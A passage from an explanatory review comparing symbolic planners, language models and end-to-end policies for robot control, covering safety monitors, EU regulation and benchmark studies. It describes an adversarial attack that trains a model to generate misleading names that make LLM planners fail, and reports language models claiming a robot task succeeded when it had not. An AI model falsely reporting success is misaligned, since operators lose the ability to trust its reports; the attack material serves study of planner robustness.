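Model checking becomes computationally demanding as programs grow, since 30 independent yes-or-no sensor readings already have more than a billion combinations. Neural networks reach the limits of verification much sooner. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. A VLA has billions of parameters and takes whole images as input. A more basic obstacle is that a proof needs a precise statement of what should hold, and nobody can define in pixels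 what makes an image show a thermostat.

### Monitors that overrule the controller

If nobody can prove that a controller is safe, engineers can add a simpler program that can override it. Lui Sha described the general scheme, known as Simplex, in 2001. A complex controller runs the machine while a monitor checks whether a simple, well-understood controller could still bring it to safety. The monitor switches to the simple controller just before that would become impossible.

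For a mobile robot, the simple controller may just brake. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 0.6 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.96 metres in that time. With 0.1 metres added for sensor error, the monitor has to brake whenever someone is within 1.41 metres. This distance doesn't depend on the policy, so the robot will stop before the person reaches it even if a VLA samples its movements, misreads its instructions or receives new weights, provided that the sensor detects the person and the brakes work.

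Monitors can detect only dangers that someone can measure. A distance sensor can't detect that the robot has picked up the wrong medicine. Some monitors, such as the language-model planner in Google's system and HELM's failure predictor, are trained networks. They may prevent many accidents, but the stopping calculation can't guarantee their reliability, because their detection rate is unknown until someone measures it.

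Stopping can be dangerous, for instance if a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. It can also leave the robot in a position unlike any in the demonstrations its learned policy was trained on. A monitor with a wide safety margin will interrupt often, so engineers have to test the robot with the monitor running.

### The rules in December 2026

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, for example to stop a robot when someone opens a gate. ISO 10218, the main standard for factory robots, refers to the more general ISO 13849-1 for how dependable such functions must be. According to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d and category 3. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the function.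 The 2025 edition was the first major revision since then, and its main change was to make the functional-safety requirements more explicit (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025).

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and, in its second part, their integration into complete systems (ISO, 2025). It excludes military, space, underwater and medical uses, among others (Standards New Zealand, *ISO 10218-2:2025*, 2025). A humanoid that fetches medicine in someone's home therefore needs a different standard.

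Standards are voluntary, but in the European Union a manufacturer who follows a listed one benefits from a presumption that the product meets the law. The law itself is changing:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, enters into force |
| 7 September 2026 | The EU lists ISO 10218:2025 under the old Machinery Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive |
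| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Those duties begin for AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery are due |

The old directive still applies in December 2026, and manufacturers will probably need a new listing of ISO 10218 under its replacement, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation doesn't apply to seagoing vessels or machinery installed on them, so it might not cover the robot that fetches thermostats for a ship's mechanic.

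The AI Act will affect most robots only indirectly. With the Omnibus, the European Union moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the act's articles apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came late and was long contentious. The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". An AI function that only assists users or improves performance isn't automatically high-risk, as long as its failure wouldn't endanger anyone, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

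### Can a stochastic model be certified?

People who favour symbolic systems sometimes argue that regulators can't certify a stochastic model at all. The Machinery Regulation doesn't support this. It has a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and an independent body has to assess them before sale. There would be little point in an assessment that no product could pass. Its requirements for control systems concern hazards, limits and records:

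| Requirement | Learned policy | Symbolic system |
|---|---|---|
| Faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | Hard to show for the policy alone, easier with an independent monitor | Proofs help with the logic, but perception needs testing |
| The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | A monitor can enforce the space; the task is harder, since a VLA may misread an instruction | Both are easy to write down as rules |
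| The machine must record its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year | Possible with inputs, outputs and software versions | Possible, and easier to read |
| Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it will do and why | Can generate an explanation, which may not match the real cause | Can report the rules and facts it used |

The second, third and fourth rows concern machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. Neither the four rows nor the AI Act requires the same input to produce the same output. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently. A sampling policy with a low and well-measured failure rate could provide that consistency, and performance level d is itself defined by a probability.

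It isn't settled whether a network with fixed weights counts as "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that most deployed models stop learning before they go into service, but it reads the regulation as concerned with a system's capabilities as well as when it learns, which could include fixed networks. On a literal reading, Soar fits the description better than a frozen VLA, because chunking adds rules while the robot works. The regulation also forbids a machine from changing its rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, so a manufacturer might have to restrict chunking or switch it off.

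The European Union's AI Act applies to symbolic systems too. Symbolic AI, expert systems and search are on the EU's list of technologies that assessors may apply to cover. For systems that involve no training, the act's rules on data quality apply only to the data used for testing.

The argument is stronger as a claim about evidence. Suppose a manufacturer wanted a VLA to perform a safety function at level d, with only operating experience as evidence. By the 3/*N* rule, showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours would take about three million hours without such a failure. A single robot would need more than 340 years, and a fleet of 1,000 about four months, during which nobody could change the software. In practice, ISO 13849-1 uses failure rates for hardware and controls software errors mainly through rules for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing the program. Those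 rules assume that engineers can compare the code with a specification line by line, which isn't possible for a trained network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at all but its lowest safety level. That entry dates from a time when artificial intelligence largely meant expert systems, and its wording doesn't distinguish them from neural networks.

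A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving safety functions to conventional hardware and using the learned policy only for the robot's work. Current rules make this approach the easiest, and a symbolic planner with learned perception would probably need it too. It works well for collisions, where a certified scanner and brake can protect people. But when a robot hands out medicine, choosing the wrong bottle can harm the patient, so the component that chooses the bottle has to meet the standard of evidence itself.

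## Language models in the place of symbolic reasoners

A language model is now a serious candidate for the component that chooses which bottle a medicine robot hands over. If every relevant fact is written down, this component only has to find a valid sequence of actions. On a ship or in a hospital ward, it also has to detect when a fact is missing. Language models have become very good at finding valid sequences, but there is less evidence on how well they detect missing facts, and that evidence is less favourable.

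### Planning on paper

For years, researchers found that language models couldn't plan. In 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* described surprisingly slow progress since GPT-3 on PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems. OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason before answering, did much better than earlier models but was still far from solving everything. The problems were small, with the block-stacking tasks involving at most five blocks and requiring at most 16 steps.

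Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they revised in May 2026 to cover newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. The largest block-stacking task has 477 blocks. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A program checked every plan the language models produced.

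To test how much the models rely on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the files with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks in each domain were solved by the models and by Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three planners overall.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names scrambled |
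|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
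| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's overall lead is narrow. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini's 245. Chance also matters because each task was attempted only once, and Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones. But language models have improved steeply at these tasks. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

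The differences between domains suggest how the models solve planning tasks. Gemini is strongest where a simple rule solves every task. In Spanner, an agent must collect spanners from several places and use them to tighten nuts at a gate, so picking up every spanner on the way is enough. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often puts all the blocks on the table first and then builds the goal from scratch. This plan may be longer than necessary, but finding it takes hardly any search. Sokoban has no such rule, and because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, one bad push can make the task impossible. Gemini solved fewer Sokoban tasks than the planners did.

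With the names scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. In its reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have benefited from similar problems in its training data. But it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised. If recognition explained its score, the drop should have been larger in the domains it never recognised.

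Smaller models do much worse. According to *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and nano, set to low reasoning effort, fall quickly to nearly 0% on Transport tasks as the tasks get larger. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave 1,040 planning questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single steps, such as whether an action's preconditions hold and what state it leads to. They hardly improved answers about reachability, such as whether any sequence of actions could make a certain fact true. This weakness remained even when an agent program had the models keep files of visited states and dead ends.

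A robot needs to check preconditions to prevent illegal steps. It also needs to recognise unreachable goals, or it may keep trying an impossible job. Huang and colleagues didn't test models of Gemini 3.1 Pro's size, so the weakness they found may be smaller in such models.

### An invalid plan or no plan

Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 of the 360 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 115, but the failures have different consequences. When a sound planner fails, it runs out of time or memory and returns no plan, so the robot stays where it is and its software can call a person. A language model can return a complete plan whose fortieth step is impossible, with no sign of the error. A robot carrying out that plan may not detect the problem until it is holding a part and has half emptied a cupboard.

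A plan checker removes this difference, but it needs the same PDDL model as a classical planner. Engineers with that model can also run a planner on it, and use the language model only for tasks that the planner can't solve. Choosing the better of Gemini and the best planner in each domain would have solved 282 of the 360 tasks. Engineers without a PDDL model gain most from a language model, because they can describe the job in ordinary words, but then they have nothing to check the plan against.

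The planners need far less computing power than the language models. They run on one processor core and typically take seconds on the tasks they solve, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single scrambled task. The language models can produce long valid plans, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5, but Corrêa and colleagues say that planners still have a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest plan.

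Jendrik Seipp, one of the three researchers, writes in the abstract of an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that a language model is still rarely the best choice as the planner itself. Seipp prefers having the model write parts of a planner, as described earlier, because this is faster and cheaper and can preserve guarantees such as finding the shortest plan.

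### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings are a mild test because they contain no false hints. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to generate names that make other models fail. It replaced the names of all the actions, predicates and objects in a task, and a reasoning model from DeepSeek was given the renamed task to plan. Training rewarded the small model when the plan failed, with a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. Only the names changed, and a symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task was still solvable.

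One of their three tasks is to pick up a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1's success rates were as follows:

| How DeepSeek-R1 plans | Ordinary names | Random English words | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the plan in one go | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Gets up to three attempts, with errors from a plan checker | 85% | 75% | 27% |
| Chooses one action at a time and sees the result | 99% | 92% | 53% |
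| Translates the task into a formal problem and writes code to solve it | 98% | 93% | 3% |

The attack worked almost as well on OpenAI's o4-mini, although the small model had never trained against o4-mini. When o4-mini wrote the plan in one go, its score fell from 93% to 16%.

Surprisingly, the method that uses a formal solver failed most often, probably because the language model must first translate the task for the solver, which can't correct errors in the translation. Seeing the result of each action helped more. On the easiest task, walking to a named object, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 92% of the time when it acted step by step, compared with 29% when it wrote the whole plan at once.

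When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each misleading name, it recovered most of them, even in the vocabularies where its plans had failed. Most of its plans succeeded when it used the recovered names. So it had the necessary information but didn't use it while planning. Translating the names in a separate step before planning might prevent many of these failures.

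A robot handling a ship's spare parts is more likely to encounter arbitrary part codes than names chosen to confuse it, although an attacker could rename the parts. The results with random words are therefore a better guide to how such codes would affect a language model. The random words lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 10 percentage points on the door task, 3 on the walking task and 33 on stacking blocks.

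Obadinma and Zhu tested only models from 2025, and the closest evidence on newer ones is mixed. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved 13% fewer. This suggests that newer models depend less on familiar words, although random strings aren't optimised to cause failure. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models planning directly solved 0% of renamed block-stacking tasks, while its own combination of a 32-billion-parameter model and a symbolic planner solved 74% to 79%. Developers therefore have to test the specific model that their robot will use.

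### Six models in OntoAgent's place

All these tasks come with a complete list of facts, so a planner never has to detect missing information. When the mechanic orders a thermostat, however, the robot starts without a description of the part and has to detect that it is missing.

In March 2026, Oruganti and colleagues published the comparison with foundation models that they had left for future work. Because HARMONIC's two layers communicate through a fixed interface, the team could replace OntoAgent with a language model and keep the same lower layer, sensors and simulated ship. They tested a large and a small model from each of three companies: Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

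The lower layer sent sensor data twice a second, and each update triggered a call to the model. The prompt contained the conversation so far, earlier commands and their results, a record of objects seen, and the robot's current state. The model could reply to the mechanic, issue a command or wait. It had SEARCH and WAYPOINT commands, among others, as well as commands to pick up, drop and stop. It could also use a tool to open the engine's service log, which had 16 entries covering two years. According to the instructions, SEARCH stops automatically when it detects the object, but WAYPOINT doesn't.

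Each model ran the thermostat job five times using only its own knowledge and five times with an extra tool that returned OntoAgent's procedures in plain English, for a total of 30 trials in each condition. The fetching procedure states that the robot must know the part's identifying features and location before taking any physical action.

| What happened | OntoAgent (reference) | Own knowledge | Procedures available |
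|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a physical command before checking the part's features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes of the fault before opening the service log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Unsupported factual claims per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose SEARCH instead of WAYPOINT | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Finished the job | 100% | 47% | 83% |

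The procedures helped a great deal but did not reduce the number of unsupported claims. With them, the models expressed uncertainty in 93% of trials, up from 43%, so they sounded more careful without becoming more accurate. A mechanic who takes cautious wording as a sign of reliability would trust them too much.

Choosing WAYPOINT always ruined the job. It happened in 15 trials, 13 of them without the procedures, and no model recovered from it. Oruganti and colleagues call these cascade failures, because one wrong choice led to further errors:

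- In seven trials, the robot repeated the same behaviour in a loop.
- In four, the model reported success although the robot had never found the thermostat.
- In three, the robot stalled.
- In one, the model lost track of where the robot was.

The four false reports would be the most dangerous on a real ship, because the mechanic would have no obvious reason to check.

Almost all the improvement in checking before acting came from three of the six models. Haiku 4.5, one of the small models, improved most on every measure, while Gemini 3 Pro read the procedures but didn't improve. Opus 4.6 opened the fetching procedure in 80% of trials but never followed it. GPT-5 Mini improved without opening either procedure.

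### Is the fault architectural?

Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how language models work. They argue that if the models had only lacked knowledge, supplying the procedures should have solved the problem. Most trials still went wrong in some way, so the researchers think a knowledge-based architecture should keep authority over monitoring, diagnosis and the choice of action.

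The comparison with OntoAgent can't support this by itself. OntoAgent's own run served as the reference, so its perfect scores follow from the definition of correct behaviour. The problem is clearest in the measure of diagnosis, which gives credit for naming possible causes before opening the service log, as OntoAgent did. But reading the log first is a reasonable way to diagnose an engine, and OntoAgent needed the log to learn that the thermostat was old. People who knew what the job required had also already written the choice of SEARCH into OntoAgent's script. A fairer test would use faults and orders chosen by outsiders after both systems were finished.

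Acting too early is a fault, but it seldom stopped the robot from finishing in these trials. With the procedures available, 18 of the 30 trials included a premature command and 25 finished, so at least 13 did both. Presumably the invented features didn't matter because the part was easy to find. In a store room full of similar thermostats, the same behaviour could lead the robot to bring the wrong one.

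There are also too few trials to conclude much about any one model. By the calculation in the previous section, five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The significance tests treat the 30 trials in each condition as independent, but each of the six models repeated the same task five times. The trials also cover only one scenario, so they don't show whether the same three models would improve in another.

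OntoAgent automatically retrieves the script attached to its goal, while the language models had access to the procedure but had to open it themselves. GPT-5 Mini never did, so its remaining failures could be due to missing knowledge. Putting the procedure in the prompt would have removed this doubt. Missing knowledge wouldn't explain Opus 4.6's failure to follow a procedure it had opened, which is the best evidence for the architectural conclusion.

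The settings may also have hurt the models' performance. Oruganti and colleagues say they ran all six at temperature zero. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5 Mini returns an error if a request includes a temperature setting, so it can't have run as described, and GPT-5.2 accepts one only with reasoning switched off. AWS's *Extended thinking* says Claude's thinking mode is incompatible with a modified temperature. If these models did run at zero, GPT-5.2 and probably both Claude models answered without reasoning first. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Nearly half of the cascade failures were loops, and the low temperature may have contributed to any that came from the Gemini models.

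Calling a model twice a second leaves it little time to reason, since a model that reasons for ten seconds would miss twenty updates. Corrêa and colleagues got their best planning results from models that could reason for as long as their limits allowed, so those results don't conflict with the poor ones on the ship.

Oruganti and colleagues deny that latency caused the cascade failures, but they explain the failures by saying that models using WAYPOINT couldn't process the sensor data fast enough to stop the robot. A faster model might avoid the first overshoot, and so might a lower layer that stops the robot whenever it detects the part, which is essentially what SEARCH does. Latency doesn't explain why the models then failed to turn back, or why some reported a thermostat that the robot had never found. In 2025, Oruganti and colleagues also claimed speed as one of the advantages of cognitive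 architectures, so comparing speed is fair, but saying that language models are slow is different from saying that they can't monitor what they know.

### Adding the missing check

The experiment had no program to check the model's commands before the robot carried them out. OntoAgent has such a check, and engineers could add one to a language model. Before passing on a SEARCH command, the program would confirm that every feature in it came from the mechanic's words or a sensor reading, and that the location was in the robot's memory. If anything was missing, the program would reject the command and return an error to the model naming the missing item. The model could still invent features, but it couldn't send the robot to look for them. In the household simulations described earlier, limiting a language model to legal actions raised its success considerably.

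Checking commands isn't enough, however. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) put language models at the centre of a robot's cognitive architecture in a simulated home. The models acted through a few tools. When a tool couldn't carry out a command, it returned the reason, such as that the spot for placing an object was occupied. The models could use this feedback to change their plans, and they completed structured tasks such as putting objects on a shelf. But they sometimes didn't complete tasks that required several steps in sequence, and sometimes reported success when the task had failed. The model itself decided when a task was over and whether it had succeeded, so the robot also needs a separate check that the goal has been reached.

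Oruganti and colleagues anticipate the proposal to add checks, and write that chain-of-thought reasoning, forced tool calls and extra models for verification would gradually rebuild the guarantees that a cognitive architecture has by design. They ask whether the result would be simpler, more reliable or easier to certify than an architecture built for the purpose. They are right that a program comparing a command with a list of known facts is doing symbolic reasoning, but only a little of it. Such a program doesn't need an ontology of engines or a semantic analysis of every sentence, so the argument supports explicit checks more than it supports OntoAgent as a whole. Oruganti and colleagues could add a third condition to their experiment to test whether a language model with such checks would match OntoAgent.

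They also point out that writing the plain-English procedures took about as much effort and expertise as entering the same knowledge in the ontology. If a language model needs equally detailed instructions, it saves little work on jobs that engineers can describe in advance. It would save more on unexpected jobs, since the models finished 14 of 30 trials with no procedures, whereas OntoAgent needs a script for the job.

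Their answer on fine-tuning is weaker. They argue that explicit instructions are a stronger intervention than training on examples, so training is unlikely to succeed where instructions fail. But training often produces abilities that a prompt can't. When Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the same instructions, GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, a difference they attribute mainly to GPT-5's training for reasoning. A developer could likewise train a model on many orders with missing details and reward it for asking first. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a framework that helps language-model agents judge when to use what they know and when to look for new evidence. That work mostly concerns answering questions, so it doesn't show that the same approach would work on a robot. But given that work, it is hard to rule out training on the basis of an experiment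 that didn't test it.

All six of HARMONIC's models now have successors. Nobody has reported running the thermostat job with GPT-6 Astra, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes its performance when controlling robots directly. Unlike the models in HARMONIC, it often notices a failed action, changes its approach and recovers. Given ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it completed about three quarters of the attempts it had not finished within the normal limit. Real robots can't rely on retries as easily, because safety, wear and time limit them.

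Some of HARMONIC's problems remain in a milder form. GPT-6 Astra often has trouble verifying that a physical task has succeeded and identifying which condition is unmet. If the world changes while it reasons, its observations can be out of date by the time the robot acts. It also loses track of the side effects of its actions, and in one example left a refrigerator open while working on the next step. A small program could list every door the robot opens and mark the task complete only when all of them are closed again.

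## Planners against end-to-end policies in manipulation

Oruganti and colleagues replaced OntoAgent with language models and kept the rest of the robot the same. Researchers who work on robot arms have mostly compared whole systems instead. They test a planner that has its own perception and its own way of moving the arm against an end-to-end policy, a single network that turns images and an instruction into movement. Planners won two such comparisons in 2026 by wide margins, but most of the difference seems to come from how precisely each system moves and how well it interprets the instruction, and less from planning.

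### Towers of Hanoi at Tufts

At Tufts University, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, had a simulated arm play the Towers of Hanoi with blocks. They compared three systems:

- The end-to-end VLA is π0 with further training on 300 recorded episodes. Half of the episodes are complete three-block games, and the rest start from random legal arrangements. Its only instruction is "Play Towers of Hanoi".
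- The planner-guided VLA is π0 with similar training, but with a separate instruction for each pick and each placement. In the tests it received the steps of a perfect plan one at a time, and a detector in the simulator triggered the next instruction when a step was complete.
- The neuro-symbolic system combines a classical planner with small diffusion policies for the movements. It learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block and never saw a complete game. A trained detector estimates where each block is, and each policy receives only the positions of the relevant objects, measured from the gripper.

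| | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA | Planner with learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success with three blocks (7 moves) | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks (15 moves) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Average progress, three blocks | 49.6% | 23.9% | 97.3% |
| Average progress, four blocks | 2.5% | 3.6% | 84.4% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
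| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

Duggan and colleagues say that every success rate comes from 50 episodes. That can't be true of all of them, since 95% of 50 isn't a whole number, but the gaps between the rates are far too large to come from chance.

The neuro-symbolic system trained in 34 minutes on one graphics card, while each VLA took about 40 hours. Training the end-to-end VLA used 68.5 megajoules, about 80 times as much as the neuro-symbolic system, and the gap would be wider if the figure included π0's original training. But 68.5 megajoules is only about 19 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars' worth of electricity, so the difference matters little to someone who trains one robot once. The energy used per attempt matters more for a robot that works all day on a battery. Dividing that energy by the success rate gives about 23 kilojoules per finished game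 for the end-to-end VLA and 0.9 for the neuro-symbolic system. These figures cover only the computer, because the arm was simulated.

### How much of the gap is planning?

The end-to-end VLA succeeded at 87% of single moves, and the planner-based system at 99%. If the seven moves of the three-block game succeed independently, the VLA should complete 38% of games (0.87⁷) and the planner-based system 93% (0.99⁷). The observed rates were 34% and 95%. A robot that always knew the right move but handled blocks as inaccurately as this VLA would therefore have done about as badly. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the VLA's failures to inaccurate movement. The VLA often retried a missed grasp but repeatedly failed to reach the right position.

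The planner-guided VLA is even stronger evidence for this reading, because it had a perfect plan and finished none of its 50 games. At its success rate for single moves, it would be expected to finish only 3% of games, so this result isn't surprising. Training on separate instructions had apparently made π0 worse at moving blocks. Duggan and colleagues didn't expect this, since step-by-step instructions had helped π0 in its developers' tests. They suggest that each type of instruction covered too many different movements, whereas the end-to-end version had partly memorised one long sequence.

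The close match for the end-to-end VLA is partly luck, because its failures weren't independent. Many of its games stopped after four of the 14 picks and placements, and most of those that got further were completed. If moves were independent, only half of the games that got through two moves would have got through the remaining five. The progress figures imply that failed games ended after 3.3 steps on average, rather than the roughly five expected from independent failures. Perhaps one early step is much harder than the others, or perhaps some starting positions make the whole game harder. The formula overestimates success when steps differ in difficulty and underestimates it when games do, so the two errors may have roughly cancelled out.

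Inaccurate movement doesn't explain the four-block results. Over 15 moves, the single-move success rates predict that the planner's system would win 86% of games, not far from the observed 78%, and that the end-to-end VLA would win 12%. The VLA lost all 50 games, which at the predicted rate would happen only about once in 700 repetitions of the experiment.

Both VLAs usually went wrong on the first move. With three blocks, the top block has to go to the right-hand platform first, but with four it has to go to the middle one. The VLAs appeared to carry out the three-block movement anyway. They completed the first placement only when the arm accidentally dropped the block while passing over the middle platform.

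The end-to-end VLA failed at planning here. It had learned a sequence of movements and couldn't work out a new one, whereas the planner derived the longer solution from the same operators. This difference is the study's best evidence for explicit planning.

The planner-guided VLA failed in the same way for a different reason. It didn't follow the instruction to use the middle platform, so the planner couldn't help. In the complete games it had trained on, the top block of the starting tower presumably always went right, so the network could predict the movement from the image and ignore the instruction. Ai and colleagues describe the same problem in their training data.

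Duggan and colleagues also tried language models as planners, giving them images of the start and the goal. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest, while two small open models never produced a valid plan. If GPT-5 had planned for the neuro-symbolic system's skills, about 80% of three-block games might still have succeeded (0.84 × 0.95). Replacing the planner would thus have lowered the success rate by roughly 15 percentage points, compared with the 95 points lost when the planner-guided VLA made the movements.

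### Was π0 at a disadvantage?

The neuro-symbolic system had information that π0 lacked. Its detector had learned to locate the blocks, and people had labelled the states in its demonstrations and supplied the feasible transitions between them, which convey many of the puzzle's rules. It was also an earlier design from the same laboratory, while π0 was a general model from 2024 that the team trained with default settings. But π0 trained on six times as many episodes, including episodes of the exact three-block game used in the test.

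By default, the public training script for π0 converts target positions into movements relative to the arm's current position. This setting was wrong for this data because the recordings already contained relative movements, but the team left it on to stay consistent with the released code. They disclose this in a footnote and say that switching it off doesn't qualitatively change the trends.

Without figures, that could still allow for a large difference in results. The setting could plausibly make movements less accurate, and inaccurate movement was the VLA's main problem. If its single-move success rate rose from 87% to 93%, its predicted success rate in three-block games would rise from 38% to 60%. The planner would still be well ahead, so the trend would be the same, but its lead would be much smaller. A better setting seems less likely to help much in the four-block game.

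### TiPToP, a planner that needs no demonstrations

Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, tested a planner on real arms and everyday objects. They first published the work in March 2026 and later revised it. Leslie Kaelbling, who argued for models in the 2025 debate, is one of the developers. TiPToP uses task and motion planning and gets everything it knows about objects from networks that other groups had already trained:

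1. The robot takes one stereo image of the table with the camera on its wrist.
2. One network estimates the distance to every visible point, and another proposes ways to grasp the objects.
3. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model, names the objects, marks where they are, and turns the instruction into a symbolic goal such as `On(crackers, tray)`.
4. A program builds a solid shape around the visible points of each object. By default, this shape has no hollows, so a banana becomes a thick wedge.
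5. The planner lists possible sequences of picks and placements. For each one, it adjusts a large batch of candidate grasps and positions on a graphics card until some of them satisfy every constraint.
6. The arm carries out the whole plan in open loop.

In one example, someone asks the robot to serve peanut butter crackers on each of two trays. Gemini identifies the right packets among several snacks, and the planner first moves a soda can that blocks every grasp on one packet.

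Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID on the same instructions and starting scenes. π0.5-DROID is a version of π0.5 further trained on 350 hours of demonstrations from DROID, a robot setup that many laboratories share.

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: one object, nothing else in the way | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractors: other objects on the table | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
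| Semantic: "the largest toy", "the matching plate" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step: packing, or clearing an obstacle first | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP had 43 more successes in total. It had 31 more on tasks with distractors or indirect descriptions, 17 more on multi-step tasks, and five fewer on simple tasks. Most of the tasks with distractors or indirect descriptions involve only one or two objects, so the order of actions hardly matters. TiPToP's advantage there probably comes from Gemini, which identifies the object the instruction refers to. Gemini is also a learned model, so this advantage isn't evidence for symbolic reasoning as such, although the symbolic goal lets the planner use Gemini's answer.

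The gap also varied with who ran the trials. In the developers' laboratory, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5-DROID in 9. A University of Pennsylvania team, whose members are co-authors but didn't build the system, found a smaller gap of 42 to 27 out of 75. In simulation, the score was 28 to 19 out of 50. These differences may reflect the tasks more than the testers. But the Pennsylvania team ran only one multi-step task, putting AirPods in a cup, and π0.5-DROID did better on it, succeeding in three of five attempts to TiPToP's one. TiPToP's lead on multi-step tasks therefore comes entirely from the developers' laboratory and from simulation.

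π0.5-DROID had clear wins of its own. In simulation it put a banana in a bin in nine of ten attempts, while TiPToP never did because of the shape it had built for the banana. π0.5-DROID also moved the red cubes to a plate in all five attempts, and TiPToP in one. TiPToP doesn't look again after it starts moving, so it can't retry a grasp that slips.

TiPToP was faster than π0.5-DROID when it succeeded at putting crackers on a tray, even though it planned first. It took 15 seconds on average, including seven to look and plan, compared with 32 for π0.5-DROID. The VLA often hovered over an object or tried the same grasp several times.

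### A larger test in simulation

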